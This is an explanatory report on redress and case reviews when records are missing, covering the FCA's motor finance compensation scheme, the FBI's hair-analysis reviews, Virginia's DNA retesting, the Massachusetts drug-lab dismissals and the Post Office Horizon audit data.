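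A loan with commission of £120 or less does not qualify, but a lender that has found a discretionary arrangement must treat the loan as qualifying unless it can prove the commission was that low.

### Calculating the loss

In the most extreme cases, the lender repays the whole commission with interest. These are loans where the commission was at least 50% of the cost of credit and at least 22.5% of the sum borrowed, and which also involved an undisclosed tie or discretionary arrangement. Mr Johnson's loan was just above both thresholds.

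Most borrowers get an average of two amounts. One is the commission. The other is an estimate of what they overpaid, which the lender finds by recalculating the loan with its annual percentage rate (APR) cut by 21%. If the actual payments and the agreed payment schedule are both missing, the lender estimates the monthly payment from the standard formula for a loan repaid in equal instalments:

M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

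Here P is the amount borrowed, r is the APR divided by 12, and n is the number of months. Suppose someone borrowed £8,000 for four years at 12%, through a dealer who earned £600 from a discretionary arrangement. The formula gives a monthly payment of £210.67. Cutting the rate by 21%, to 9.48%, reduces the payment to £200.91. The difference is about £469 over the loan, so the borrower's redress before interest is (£600 + £469)/2, or about £534. Interest would raise this to roughly £870 if the loan began in January 2010 and the lender paid at the end of 2027.

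Several caps limit the result. One is 90% of the commission plus interest, which in this example is slightly above the result and so doesn't reduce it. A borrower whose rate was among the lowest 5% on the market that year gets nothing under this method.

A lender that lacks some of these numbers must first try to reconstruct them from the records of similar borrowers. It may also ask the borrower or a credit reference agency. If reconstruction fails, the rules supply default values.

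| Missing information | What the lender uses |
|---|---|
| APR | Median for its loans through the same dealer that financial year |
| Commission | Median for its loans through the same dealer that financial year |
| Amount borrowed | Trade-guide value of the car, less 10% for a deposit |
| Start date | First day of the month of the first known payment, or a date worked back from the last payment due |
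| End date | Last day of the month of the final known payment, or the start date plus the loan's term (48 months if unknown) |
| Early repayment | Assume that the loan ran for its full term |

These defaults are less crude than the flat payments in the American settlement because each one fills a particular gap and keeps the borrower's known figures. They can still be wrong. If the dealer's median commission was £600 but this borrower's was £800, she should have received about £634 before interest, £100 more than she did. The shortfall is half the £200 error in the commission because the formula averages the commission with another figure.

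The 21% cut itself allows for some missing evidence. The equivalent cut for loans made from April 2014 is 17%. *FCA motor finance redress scheme*, a guide by Castle, Arthur and Manchanda from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, attributes the higher figure for older loans partly to a lack of data.

### When the FCA told firms to keep records

The rules list the records the FCA expected firms to have kept. For discretionary commission, firms should hold records for any loan that ended on or after 11 January 2018. For the other features, the date is 20 December 2018.

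Both dates are six years before the FCA intervened. According to Grant Thornton's timeline, the FCA opened its review of past commission in January 2024 and extended its pause on complaints to other kinds of commission that December. The usual time limit for a claim in England, Wales and Northern Ireland is also six years after the loan ends. The FCA was in effect telling firms to keep whatever records they would still have under a six-year retention period.

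The instruction protected very few of the records needed for the older scheme, which covers loans made from April 2007 to March 2014. A four-year loan that ended on 11 January 2018 began on 11 January 2014, so the instruction protected the records of four-year loans from less than three months of that seven-year period. For longer loans, it covered somewhat more of the period.

If the FCA had issued the same instruction when it banned discretionary commission in January 2021, it would have protected records of four-year loans made since January 2011, which covers more than three of the seven years. Although a ban on new sales did not necessarily mean that firms would have to review old ones, the regulator had already concluded that the practice harmed customers, and a temporary halt to deletion would have cost little compared with a £9.1 billion scheme. ASIC's advice to secure evidence as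 early as possible applies to regulators too.

### Who should bear the doubt

Lenders objected that nobody could judge such old sales fairly. In STV News' *Records may not exist for car finance compensation, says car loan industry*, Stephen Haddrill, head of their trade body, the Finance and Leasing Association, questioned whether a fair scheme could go back to 2007. Some claims were up to 18 years old, and The Independent's *Motor finance* reported concerns that some firms' records might be "patchy at best".

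The objection has some force. A lender that told a customer everything in 2009 and properly deleted the file in 2019 may now have to compensate her because it cannot prove what it told her. Data protection law discourages firms from keeping personal information longer than they need it.

The counterargument is that any doubt should be resolved against the lender, because it was responsible for the disclosure, controlled the records and decided how long to keep them. The claims are also so late because borrowers who did not know about the commission had no reason to complain while the file still existed. English law already allows for this, since the six-year limit does not start while a lender or its agent deliberately conceals a relevant fact that the borrower could not reasonably have discovered.

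The FCA also argued that leaving out the older loans would not eliminate the claims, because lenders were already liable for them. It estimated that without a scheme, firms would pay £6 billion more to resolve their liabilities, including £1.3 billion for loans made before April 2014.

The reply is convincing on disclosure, but the FCA did not apply the same reasoning to the earlier question of whether the loan had a qualifying feature. On that question, missing evidence counts against the borrower. One argument for that choice is that only about 37% of the 32.5 million agreements are eligible. If undocumented loans resemble the rest, presuming that they all qualified would be wrong for most of them.

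This gives lenders an incentive not to keep records. A lender that kept its contracts with dealers may owe millions of pounds, while one that lost all record of them may owe nothing. Paying about £300 to each borrower whose records are missing (the average payment multiplied by the 37% chance of being eligible) would remove most of that advantage. It would also underpay everyone who was eligible and pay many people who were not, as the American settlement did.

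Lenders that kept records also benefit from other parts of the rules. A carmaker's own finance company does not have to compensate a customer for a tie if it can show that its branding made the connection obvious in the showroom, the marketing and the loan agreement. Slaughter and May, a law firm, expects this to reduce such lenders' liability substantially if they have the evidence.

### Opting in and opting out

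The scheme includes borrowers with open complaints unless they opt out. Borrowers who have not complained get a letter only if the lender finds that their loan qualifies, and then have six months to opt in. Borrowers whose complaints were rejected before the scheme began must also opt in.

If a borrower does not answer the invitation, the lender must send a reminder and then try another way of reaching her. Many letters will go to old addresses. UK Finance, the banking trade body, published an estimate that up to 47% of people who took out motor finance in 2007 have moved. Lenders have to look for new contact details, for example through a credit reference agency.

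Even under the opt-out route, a borrower who is included by default can end up with no money. If she ignores the lender's calculation, she receives a final decision, but the lender pays only after she accepts it.

The American foreclosure programme shows how much the design can matter. When borrowers had to request a review, about 12% of those eligible did. When the regulators instead sent cheques to everyone, recipients had cashed about 81% of them by the following January. Requiring people to opt in would probably make less difference in Britain. An American borrower was asking for an investigation with an uncertain result, whereas a British borrower learns from the opt-in letter that the lender has already found a feature that may entitle her to money.

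The FCA's forecast of 75% take-up covers both British routes together, so it does not show how well either works, and no one has tested it yet. If all 12.1 million agreements led to an average payment, redress would be about £10 billion. At 75% take-up, about £2.5 billion of that would go unclaimed, on about 3 million agreements. Each 10 percentage points of take-up is worth about £1 billion.

Requiring acceptance has practical advantages. A bank account from 2009 may be closed, and a borrower should know that accepting means giving up further claims. But a lender that holds working payment details could send the money without waiting for a reply, as Australia did with many refunds of unlawful welfare debts.

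### Where the scheme stands in late 2026

According to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*, the campaign group Consumer Voice has challenged the scheme, arguing that it short-changes borrowers to protect lenders. The FCA has tried to have that challenge rejected, alleging that the group's founders were not open about their funding. Carmakers' finance companies have also challenged the scheme, and Ingham (2026) reported in June, in *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027*, that payments were unlikely before the new year.

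On 2 July the Upper Tribunal, the court hearing the cases, suspended parts of the scheme on terms that the FCA had agreed with the four challengers. Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the legal process ends, according to a note added to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). They must still write to most people who complained and are owed nothing, so many borrowers will receive a refusal before any lender has to pay compensation. The lender Lombard gives the deadlines for these letters as 18 November 2026 for newer loans and 18 January 2027 for older ones.

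According to Castle and colleagues, the FCA had split the scheme in two, separating older loans from newer ones, partly to stop a legal challenge from causing undue delay. The suspension of payments nevertheless covers both groups.

The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty* reported that the tribunal had postponed it to hear expert witnesses and make the FCA explain its calculations. While preparing its defence, the FCA found a mistake in those calculations. It had put some loans in the wrong category in the data behind the APR adjustment, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026).

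*FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reported on 26 November that the FCA expects the error to change average compensation by less than £10. Across roughly 9 million payments, that could still amount to about £90 million. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers. Lenders may settle early if they offer at least as much as the scheme would pay, but a customer who accepts gives up any further claim and could not claim the difference if the corrected figure turned out to be higher.

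## Reviews of past crime-laboratory work in the United States

A crime laboratory that finds unreliable evidence in an old case cannot overturn the conviction itself, the way a bank can repay a customer it overcharged. Its review helps a prisoner only if someone tells him the result and he can take it to court. The FBI's laboratory has been through two such reviews. The first ran from 1996 to 2004, and the second began in 2012, after DNA tests cleared three men whom the first had failed to help.

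### The task force of 1996

In 1994 Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the laboratory, complained that some of his colleagues were giving scientifically unsupported evidence. The Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated and published a critical report in April 1997. The department had set up a small task force in 1996, and after the report it told the task force to review convictions involving 13 of the criticised examiners. The Inspector General's *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014) describes that review.

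The FBI found 7,609 cases in which at least one of the 13 had analysed evidence or testified, and at least 2,893 of them had ended in a conviction. The task force then asked the prosecutors' offices that had won the convictions to decide whether the laboratory's evidence had been material, which roughly means that the result might well have been different without it. The task force sent 338 cases to outside scientists, who completed reviews of 312, about 4% of the original 7,609.

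Some of this narrowing was sensible, since acquitted defendants do not need a review, but other cuts were made for convenience. The FBI would not search for cases from before 1985 because its computerised database did not go back that far. Yet according to notes of a 1998 telephone call, there was a handwritten log of hair and fibre cases from 1982 onwards and a separate computer system with explosives reports from as early as 1972. The Inspector General found no sign that anyone had asked how much work a manual search would take.

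Between 1998 and 2003 the department and the FBI removed another 18 categories of case. They dropped defendants who had died or been deported, defendants who should have finished their sentences more than six years earlier, and cases where the files had been purged or the prosecutor did not answer. For most categories the task force did not count the cases it removed, and the Inspector General could not identify the defendants. HSE's rule that every number in the register must end with a result beside it would have prevented this.

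The task force never had more than two lawyers and three paralegals, plus a few interns and clerical staff. Only one person, who had joined as a student intern, worked on it from beginning to end.

### A review on paper

The scientists read the examiner's report, his handwritten "bench notes" and any transcript of his testimony, but did not look at any hairs, fibres or explosives. They answered five questions with "yes", "no" or "unable to determine", including whether the testimony was consistent with the notes. A senior lawyer on the task force called this a "cursory paper review" and worried about the FBI's plan to have scientists read as many as 100 cases a day. In practice, the two hair and fibre specialists, Cathryn Levine and Steve Robertson, spent about an hour on most cases.

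More than half of the 312 cases involved hair or fibre analysis by one examiner, Michael Malone. His notes were in pencil, undated and often indecipherable. A hair comparison produces no printout or measurement, so the notes are the only record of what the examiner saw. Robertson told the Inspector General that an examiner could write down almost anything and call it a match.

Even so, the paper review found problems in about 96% of Malone's cases. The Inspector General's staff analysed 50 of the scientists' reports and found that in 47 of them Malone's notes did not support his written results. In 17 of the 26 cases with a transcript, his testimony was inconsistent with his notes.

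These findings show that Malone's evidence was unreliable, but not whether a particular hair came from a particular defendant. Mitochondrial DNA testing, which the FBI had been using on hair since 1996, could have ruled out some of the defendants. The task force did not have any evidence re-examined, even when a scientist recommended it or a prosecutor asked. The Inspector General accepted that retesting everything would have been slow and expensive, but the requests covered only a few cases.

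The reviewers also lacked the rules that Malone should have followed. The head of his old unit told them that no written protocols had existed, but the Inspector General's staff later found a 1977 FBI manual on the internet. It stated that hairs do not have enough unique features to identify one person to the exclusion of everyone else. Malone had told juries otherwise, and with the manual the reviewers could have shown that he had broken the FBI's own guidance.

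Levine resigned after a week. She thought the form should have asked whether the testimony was accurate, since testimony can be consistent with bad notes. The FBI also would not let her keep copies of her case notes or report Malone to the ethics committee of a professional board they both belonged to. The FBI never replaced her. Of the 14 scientists who reviewed cases in all disciplines, four worked for the FBI laboratory. A former FBI lawyer recalled that outside laboratories hesitated to take part because they worried about their future relationship with the bureau. The foreclosure consultants, whom the servicers paid, faced a similar pressure.

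The work was also slow. The FBI let hair and fibre cases accumulate until there were enough to justify flying a scientist to Washington, even though he would only be reading photocopies there. Across all 312 cases, finished reports took an average of 380 days to return. The case of Donald Gates, who was serving 20 years to life for rape and murder, waited more than seven months for a review that took 45 minutes.

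Levine's findings in May 1999 should have led the department to widen its search, for example by reviewing all of Malone's cases and a sample of his colleagues' work, but it did neither. At least seven examiners in the unit had given testimony much like his. Santae Tribble and Kirk Odom were convicted in 1980 and 1981 with the help of hair evidence from two other examiners. The task force missed their cases because of both the dates and the examiners involved. They served 27 and 21½ years before DNA tests exonerated them.

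### Defendants who were never told

When a scientist finished a report, the task force posted it to the prosecutor with a standard letter asking him to decide whether the defendant should see it. The letter did not mention what the scientist had found or set a deadline. At first the letter also asked for a copy of anything the prosecutor sent to the defence. A new lead lawyer dropped that request in 2000, reasoning that it was pointless because the task force was not tracking disclosures.

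The 312 reviewed cases involved 402 defendants. The Inspector General could confirm that 15 of them, just under 4%, had received the report on their case. Prosecutors had said they intended to tell another 43, which would bring the share to only 14% if they all followed through. Others may have been told without the task force hearing of it, but reviewers cannot show that defendants were told unless they record the notices.

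The federal prosecutor's office in Washington received the report on Gates's case in 2004 but never passed it on. He was exonerated in 2009 through DNA testing that he had requested without knowing the report existed. He had spent 27 years in prison, about six of them after the prosecutor received the report. John Huffington, convicted in Maryland, learned about the report on his case from a journalist more than 12 years after the task force sent it to the state prosecutor.

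Justice Department officials said they had met their legal obligations by alerting prosecutors. The governing case, *Brady v. Maryland*, places the duty to disclose favourable evidence on the prosecution. But this arrangement relied on each prosecutor to volunteer a reason to reopen his own office's conviction. The department could have ordered its federal prosecutors to disclose the reports. It had no such power over state prosecutors, who handled most of the cases, but it could have urged them to act or written to defence lawyers itself. Janet Reno, then Attorney General, had approved a decision not to involve defence lawyers in finding cases.

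The consequences were worst for prisoners facing execution. The FBI took almost five years to identify 64 defendants on death row whose cases involved the criticised examiners. Texas executed one of them, Benjamin Boyle, four days after the Inspector General's April 1997 report. The prosecutor later said that Boyle would not have been convicted of a capital crime without Malone's testimony. Two years after the execution, Levine's review called that testimony "incorrect" and "without scientific basis". A court might still have upheld the sentence on other evidence, but Boyle had no chance to argue otherwise.

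Even with only four days to search thousands of files, the department could have warned the states before finishing the search. It could have sent governors and state attorneys general the examiners' names and asked them to check any scheduled executions. It had also had three months to prepare, because the Inspector General issued a draft of the 1997 report in January. Of the 64 death-row cases, only eight reached a scientist, and only two living defendants are known to have received the results.

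The Justice Department task force closed without publishing a final report. In 2014 the department's Inspector General recommended notifying about 2,900 defendants, whether or not a scientist had reviewed their cases, and keeping a record of each notice. The department and the FBI agreed.

### Prosecutors and defence lawyers review together

The exonerations of Gates, Tribble and Odom led the FBI and the Justice Department to begin a much larger review in July 2012. This time they brought in the Innocence Project, a legal non-profit that works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. According to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an article in the association's magazine, The Champion, the FBI and the defence groups agreed to review cases independently and then try to resolve any differences. The agreement also required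 the department to notify the defendants or their lawyers.

The parties settled the standard before they started scoring. An examiner comparing hairs under a microscope looks at more than 20 features, such as colour and the distribution of pigment. If they correspond, he can say that the hair could have come from the defendant. He cannot say how likely this is, because nobody knows how many other people have hair with the same features. In November 2012 the four organisations agreed on three ways in which an examiner could go beyond that limit:

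- He said or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
- He gave a probability, or described a match as rare in a way that suggested one. Malone told a jury that one person in 5,000 would have hair with all 20 of the features he had seen, which no published study supported.
- He used the number of hairs he had examined over the years as evidence that this match was right.

FBI scientists and lawyers tried these definitions on 12 transcripts and then wrote guidance for scoring the rest. This was a better order than in the foreclosure review, where regulators were still changing the rules after consultants had finished some files. Two people could still score the same transcript differently, as in any review that depends on readers' judgment.

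The outside defence groups that took part in the FBI's review could object to a halt but couldn't continue the work by themselves. *Federal review stalled after finding forensic errors by FBI lab unit* (Hsu, 2014) reported that nearly every case examined in the first year contained flawed testimony, and that the FBI stopped the review in August 2013. The Justice Department ordered it to resume the following July. The order came after the Inspector General criticised the earlier task force, according to the Innocence Project's *Bumps in the Road for Hair Microscopy Case Review* (2014).

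### Scoring the transcripts

The FBI has never published a full account of its methods or results. For the National Registry of Exonerations study *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (2023), Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues pieced together the figures from a press release, a later consultant's report and documents obtained under freedom of information law.

| | March 2015 | June 2018 |
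|---|---|---|
| Cases involving hair comparison | 21,700 | 23,557 |
| Cases selected for review | about 3,000 | 3,499 |
| Cases reviewed | about 500 | 2,213 |
| Trial transcripts scored | 268 | 484 |
| Transcripts with errors | 257 (96%) | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports scored | not published | 1,729 |
| Reports with errors | not published | 856 (50%) |

A case was eligible only if it predated 2000, ended in a conviction, and included hair evidence that pointed towards the defendant, with no DNA test to confirm or contradict that evidence.

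The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), issued jointly with the government, reported errors in 33 of 35 death-penalty cases. Nine of the 35 defendants had been executed and five had died of other causes. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or in a report.

The main obstacle for the FBI's review was obtaining old records. By April 2015 the FBI had been unable to review about 700 cases because police or prosecutors had not answered its requests. Transcripts were hard to obtain for trials that were at least 15 years old and sometimes more than 30. In the 2018 figures, only 22% of the reviewed cases had a scored transcript, and reviewers had to rely on the laboratory's written report for the rest.

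Reviewers found errors in 93% of transcripts but only 50% of laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think this is most likely because examiners strengthened their claims in court to help win the case. The difference could also arise because transcripts are longer and offer more opportunities for a mistake, or because many of the reports probably come from cases that ended in guilty pleas, which may differ from cases that went to trial. Whichever explanation is right, a cautious laboratory report is poor evidence that the examiner was cautious in court.

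A forensic report may not show how its findings were used, as in the case of Kevin Martin, who was later exonerated. The FBI reported that a hair on a victim's shoe was "like" Martin's, but also "like" the victim's own. The hair then fell out of its evidence bag and was lost. The prosecutor told the judge and Martin's lawyer that the FBI's technician was prepared to say the hair was Martin's, and Martin pleaded no contest to manslaughter. A reviewer who saw only the report would have found careful wording and no explanation for the plea. Similarly, a caseworker may treat an AI model's tentative recommendation as firm, and a reviewer could discover this only from a record of what the caseworker did.

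### What an error rate of 96% means

The review behind the 2015 figure scored what FBI examiners said about their hair matches, so testimony could count as erroneous even if the hair was the defendant's and he was guilty. Neither can be determined from a transcript. Some newspapers took the figure to mean that the FBI had matched the wrong hairs 96% of the time, which the review had not tested.

The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. If an examiner testified within the agreed limits about a hair that was not the defendant's, the review would count his testimony as "appropriate". To find out how often this had happened, Cole and colleagues started with 125 people exonerated after convictions that relied partly on hair comparison. State and local examiners had handled most of these cases, and under the FBI's definitions they had given erroneous testimony in only 39% of them.

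If that figure is right, a search for overstated testimony would have had a recall of 39% among these innocent people. True recall could be higher, because the researchers had complete transcripts in only about 30% of cases and may have missed some overstatements. Even so, juries convicted innocent people on evidence that a hair was "consistent with" theirs, and reviewers looking for exaggeration would have no reason to flag those cases. A search of AI transcripts for suspicious reasoning could miss biased loan decisions for the same reason.

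The review's figures are harder to judge because the government has not released the case names or transcripts, or said how often each type of error occurred. The defence groups had a good reason for withholding names, since it let each defendant decide whether to make the error public, but that does not justify withholding the scoring rules. Still, a finding that both the FBI and the defence groups accept deserves more trust than one from either alone, because the FBI had an interest in finding few errors and the defence groups in finding many.

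The review also offered more practical help than the old task force. Defence lawyers arranged for volunteers to advise the people affected. The FBI agreed to provide free DNA testing if a court ordered it or a prosecutor requested it. In federal cases, the Justice Department promised not to argue that a defendant had missed a deadline for challenging his conviction. That promise did not apply in state courts, where the examiners had given most of their testimony. The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, and it urged the states to review their work. By the end of 2023, no state had published its results.

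### Virginia's taped swabs

Virginia could answer a question that the FBI's transcripts had left unresolved, because an analyst had kept samples of the evidence. Mary Jane Burton worked at the state's crime laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s as a serologist, a specialist in typing blood and other body fluids. Evidence was usually returned to the police or the court after testing, and much of it was later destroyed, but Burton taped leftover pieces of swabs and cloth to the worksheets in her files. Courts did not yet use DNA evidence, so she cannot have kept the pieces for DNA testing.

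In 2001 the laboratory found one of these scraps in the file of Marvin Anderson, who had been convicted of rape in 1982. A DNA test cleared him. After tests on Burton's files cleared two more men, Governor Mark Warner ordered testing in a random sample of 31 old cases. In December 2005 the results cleared another two, Phillip Thurman and Willie Davidson.

Two cases out of 31 is 6.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 21%. A sample that small is nearly useless for estimating how many people were wrongly convicted. But it was enough to show that the first three exonerations were not isolated cases, and Warner ordered a search of all the laboratory's files from 1973 to 1988.

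In *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (2012), Roman, Walsh and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation, used the results from more than 600 homicide and sexual assault cases in those files to estimate a rate of wrongful conviction. They counted a case when DNA ruled out the convicted person as the source of the evidence and the known facts suggested that this supported his innocence. The rate was 5% for both crimes combined and between 8% and 15% for sexual assault alone.

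The range for sexual assault comes from using two denominators. The lower figure divides by all the convictions, which counts every inconclusive test as if it supported the verdict. The higher figure divides only by convictions where the test gave a clear result. Both calculations have the same numerator, so only about half of the convictions (8/15) must have had a clear result. Keeping physical evidence makes a clear result possible, but an old piece of cotton may be too small or too degraded to give one.

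The researchers also had few details about the trials. If DNA on a swab came from the victim's partner, it would exclude the convicted man even if he was guilty. The researchers therefore describe the results as supporting exoneration and do not say that all of these men were innocent. The estimate applies only to cases where the crime left body fluids and the file still held a sample, so it cannot be extended to burglary or fraud.

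Virginia repeated the FBI's notification failure on a smaller scale. A 2010 test cleared Bennett Barbour of a rape he had been convicted of in 1978. The authorities had the result, but Barbour did not learn of it until 2012, when a volunteer lawyer tracked him down.

Burton's own reputation suffered in 2023, when the podcast *Admissible* reported that a former trainee had raised concerns about her work in the 1970s, and the state's forensic science authorities began looking into it. Mistakes in her blood typing don't affect a DNA test on one of her swabs, but the test can mislead if she put the swab in the wrong file. Where she left no sample, a reviewer has only her notes and is in much the same position as the scientists who tried to review Malone's work.

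### Mass dismissal in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, the notes and the physical evidence were both suspect. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, admitted in 2012 that she had certified samples as illegal drugs without testing them. She had also tampered with samples so that later tests would agree with her results. In many closed cases, the drugs no longer existed. Where they did, retesting could identify what a sample now contained but could not rule out that Dookhan had added it.

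Judges at first took the cases one at a time. A defendant who wanted to withdraw a guilty plea normally had to prove that government misconduct had occurred in his own case and had affected his decision. Hardly anyone could prove the misconduct, because Dookhan had worked on tens of thousands of samples and could not reliably say which ones she had actually tested.

The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, addressed this in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014) by ruling that courts had to presume misconduct in any case where Dookhan had signed the drug certificate as one of the chemists. Prosecutors could not rebut the presumption, but the defendant still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have refused to plead guilty if he had known about her misconduct. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney* (2015), the court removed another deterrent by ruling that a defendant who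 reopened his case could not receive a harsher sentence than before.

Most of those affected still did nothing. Many had finished their sentences years earlier, and there were far too few publicly funded lawyers to represent more than 20,000 people. Prosecutors had written to the defendants in 2016, but the court found the letters inadequate. In January 2017, in a second *Bridgeman* decision, the court again refused to dismiss every case at once, but gave prosecutors 90 days to review their lists and decide which convictions they wanted to keep. To keep one, they had to certify that they could prove the charge at a new trial without using Dookhan's work, and they had to permanently drop the rest.

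This shifted the burden of acting from defendants to prosecutors, so a conviction would now be thrown out unless the prosecutor acted to keep it. That April, prosecutors dropped 21,587 cases and kept a few hundred.

Many of the people whose cases were dismissed had probably possessed the drugs they were charged with, so mass dismissal, like the payments that replaced the foreclosure review, helped people whom the fault may not have harmed. The case for dismissal is stronger than the case for those payments because there was no fixed fund to divide, so it took nothing from other victims. Most of the defendants had already served their sentences, so dismissal removed little punishment, but it cleared criminal records that could affect their jobs, housing and immigration status.

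The FBI's old task force dropped a case from its review when the files had been purged, and the conviction stood. In Massachusetts, where evidence was also missing, prosecutors lost a conviction if they could not support it with other evidence. The Massachusetts rule therefore rewarded keeping records, unlike the British test that decides which car loans qualify.

Misconduct by a second chemist, Sonja Farak, affected cases beyond those she had tested herself. Farak worked at the state's laboratory in Amherst and had been taking drugs from it for years. She used samples assigned to other chemists, as well as the reference drugs against which the laboratory compared its evidence. In 2018 the Supreme Judicial Court ordered the dismissal of convictions based on her own tests. The order also covered all methamphetamine cases from her time at the laboratory and every case the laboratory had tested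 from 2009 onwards, no matter which chemist had signed the certificate.

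## The Post Office Horizon accounts

In 2024 the British Parliament overturned convictions in bulk, as the Massachusetts judges had, but by statute. The people it cleared had been convicted on evidence from Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office introduced across its branches in 2000. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) reports that the Post Office prosecuted about 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Most were sub-postmasters, who run local branches, often inside their own shops. The Post Office was the alleged victim, and it also investigated the cases and brought them as a private prosecutor. The technology company Fujitsu ran Horizon and kept its logs.

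### How a software fault became a debt

*Judgment (No. 6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling on the software, describes how branches balanced their books. Horizon started each accounting period of four or five weeks with a figure for the cash and stock in the branch. It recorded every sale, payment and delivery, and worked out what should be there at the end of the period. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, she had a shortfall.

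A fault could create a shortfall without anyone losing money. In 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. A screen had failed to close, and each further press of "enter" recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded £32,000 in transfers, of which £24,000 existed only in the accounts. The Post Office's barrister argued that an outsider could not tell this from a person entering the transfer twice by accident. Fraser thought this helped the sub-postmasters instead, because it meant that a software error could be mistaken for a human one.

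Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office still treated the shortfall as a debt. She could pay it at once or have it taken from her future income. Her branch could not begin the next period until she had declared its accounts complete. Some sub-postmasters borrowed money to cover the gap. Others, hoping a correction would arrive, declared cash they did not have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

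Josephine Hamilton was one of them. The Post Office's investigator reported no evidence that she had stolen anything, but the Post Office kept a theft charge open until she had pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay £36,644.89. It also told her lawyers that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

### Why courts believed the computer

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this too burdensome and thought that most computer errors were obvious or came from bad data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement from April 2000, while Horizon was still being installed. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

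There is a practical case for the presumption. Middle Templar's *Abuse at the Post Office*, a barristers' magazine article, says that computer evidence is accurate in the vast majority of dishonesty cases, and a shop could hardly prove that its till was working properly every time it caught a thief. But the presumption leaves the defendant to find evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu held that evidence, and only the Post Office had a contractual right to see it. The Dalmellington fault, a software error that looked like bad data entry, also shows the weakness in the Law Commission's reasoning.

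The Post Office went further than the presumption allowed. Its investigators asked Tracy Felstead, who went to prison at 19, whether she could demonstrate how she had not stolen the money. The Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

Each conviction then made the next one easier. In January 2012 the Post Office's board heard that the business had won every prosecution in which it relied on Horizon's integrity. Many of those wins were guilty pleas, and in some cases the Post Office had insisted that the defendant not criticize Horizon. At Harjinder Butoy's trial, the jury heard as an agreed fact that the system had been working properly, and he received a 39-month sentence. When the people affected by a system cannot inspect it, years without a successful challenge are weak evidence that it works, and the same would be true of an AI system.

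In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

### What the audit data held

Fujitsu had better evidence than the branch totals. Its central archive recorded each counter transaction with its time, product, value and logged-in user. The contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, according to *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), a submission to the public inquiry into the scandal.

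Sub-postmasters could not order this data themselves. The Post Office had to send Fujitsu a form called an audit record query. A Fujitsu analyst then retrieved the files, selected the fields the Post Office wanted, exported them to a spreadsheet and posted it on a CD. Fujitsu's *Management of the prosecution support services for audit record queries* (2007) limited each query to one branch and 31 consecutive days. If the Post Office exceeded its yearly allowance, the extra queries waited until the following year. Denham, a Fujitsu manager, recalled in his *First Witness Statement* to the inquiry that Fujitsu's charges depended on the number of queries. He oversaw changes to that arrangement.

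These terms discouraged investigation of the cases that needed it, where unexplained losses had built up over a long time. Seema Misra took over a branch in Surrey in 2005, and auditors reported a shortfall there in January 2008. Her lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009. Covering her whole time at the branch would have taken at least 24 queries, and Post Office staff objected to the cost and pointed to the limit in the contract. The defence eventually received filtered data for part of the period. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,609.84, and she was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

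The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including hers. Its account of each case gives a rough idea of how often prosecutions went ahead without audit data:

| Audit data at the time of the prosecution | Cases |
|---|---|
| No sign that anyone obtained it | 21 |
| The Post Office obtained at least some | 13 |
| Unclear | 5 |

Some of the 21 files are thin, so the Post Office may have obtained data that has since disappeared. But in the other cases, the court does not describe anyone searching the data for software faults. In the case of Hughie Thomas, who received a nine-month sentence, investigators checked a small sample only for zero-value transactions.

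### What had gone by the time anyone looked

Fujitsu at first kept audit data for 18 months. It extended this to seven years in January 2004 and stopped deleting data altogether in June 2014, so the archive now begins in about June 2007. Many of the prosecutions took place before then. When the inquiry asked for the original data from February 2004 behind the Post Office's civil case against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, Fujitsu no longer had it. A search of old files found one CD from his branch, covering three weeks in March and April.

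The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu to stop deleting records much sooner. Sub-postmasters had reported unexplained losses since 2000, and Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published their complaints in 2009. Stopping the deletion that year would have preserved records back to 2002.

The surviving data also has faults. In August 2000 backup tapes failed at both of Fujitsu's data centres, and a courier lost one of the tapes on its way to be examined. Six days of records were missing, of which Fujitsu recovered five from other sources. Patterson also lists duplicated transactions and omissions caused by operators' mistakes. Fujitsu has traced about 2,400 queries since November 2002 but says it cannot check the reliability of every answer it gave.

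The inquiry also asked whether this data would have let a sub-postmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly at his branch. Patterson answered that Fujitsu could not confirm that the data was enough on its own. A transaction log shows what the software recorded, so a person looking for a fault also needs something to compare it with.

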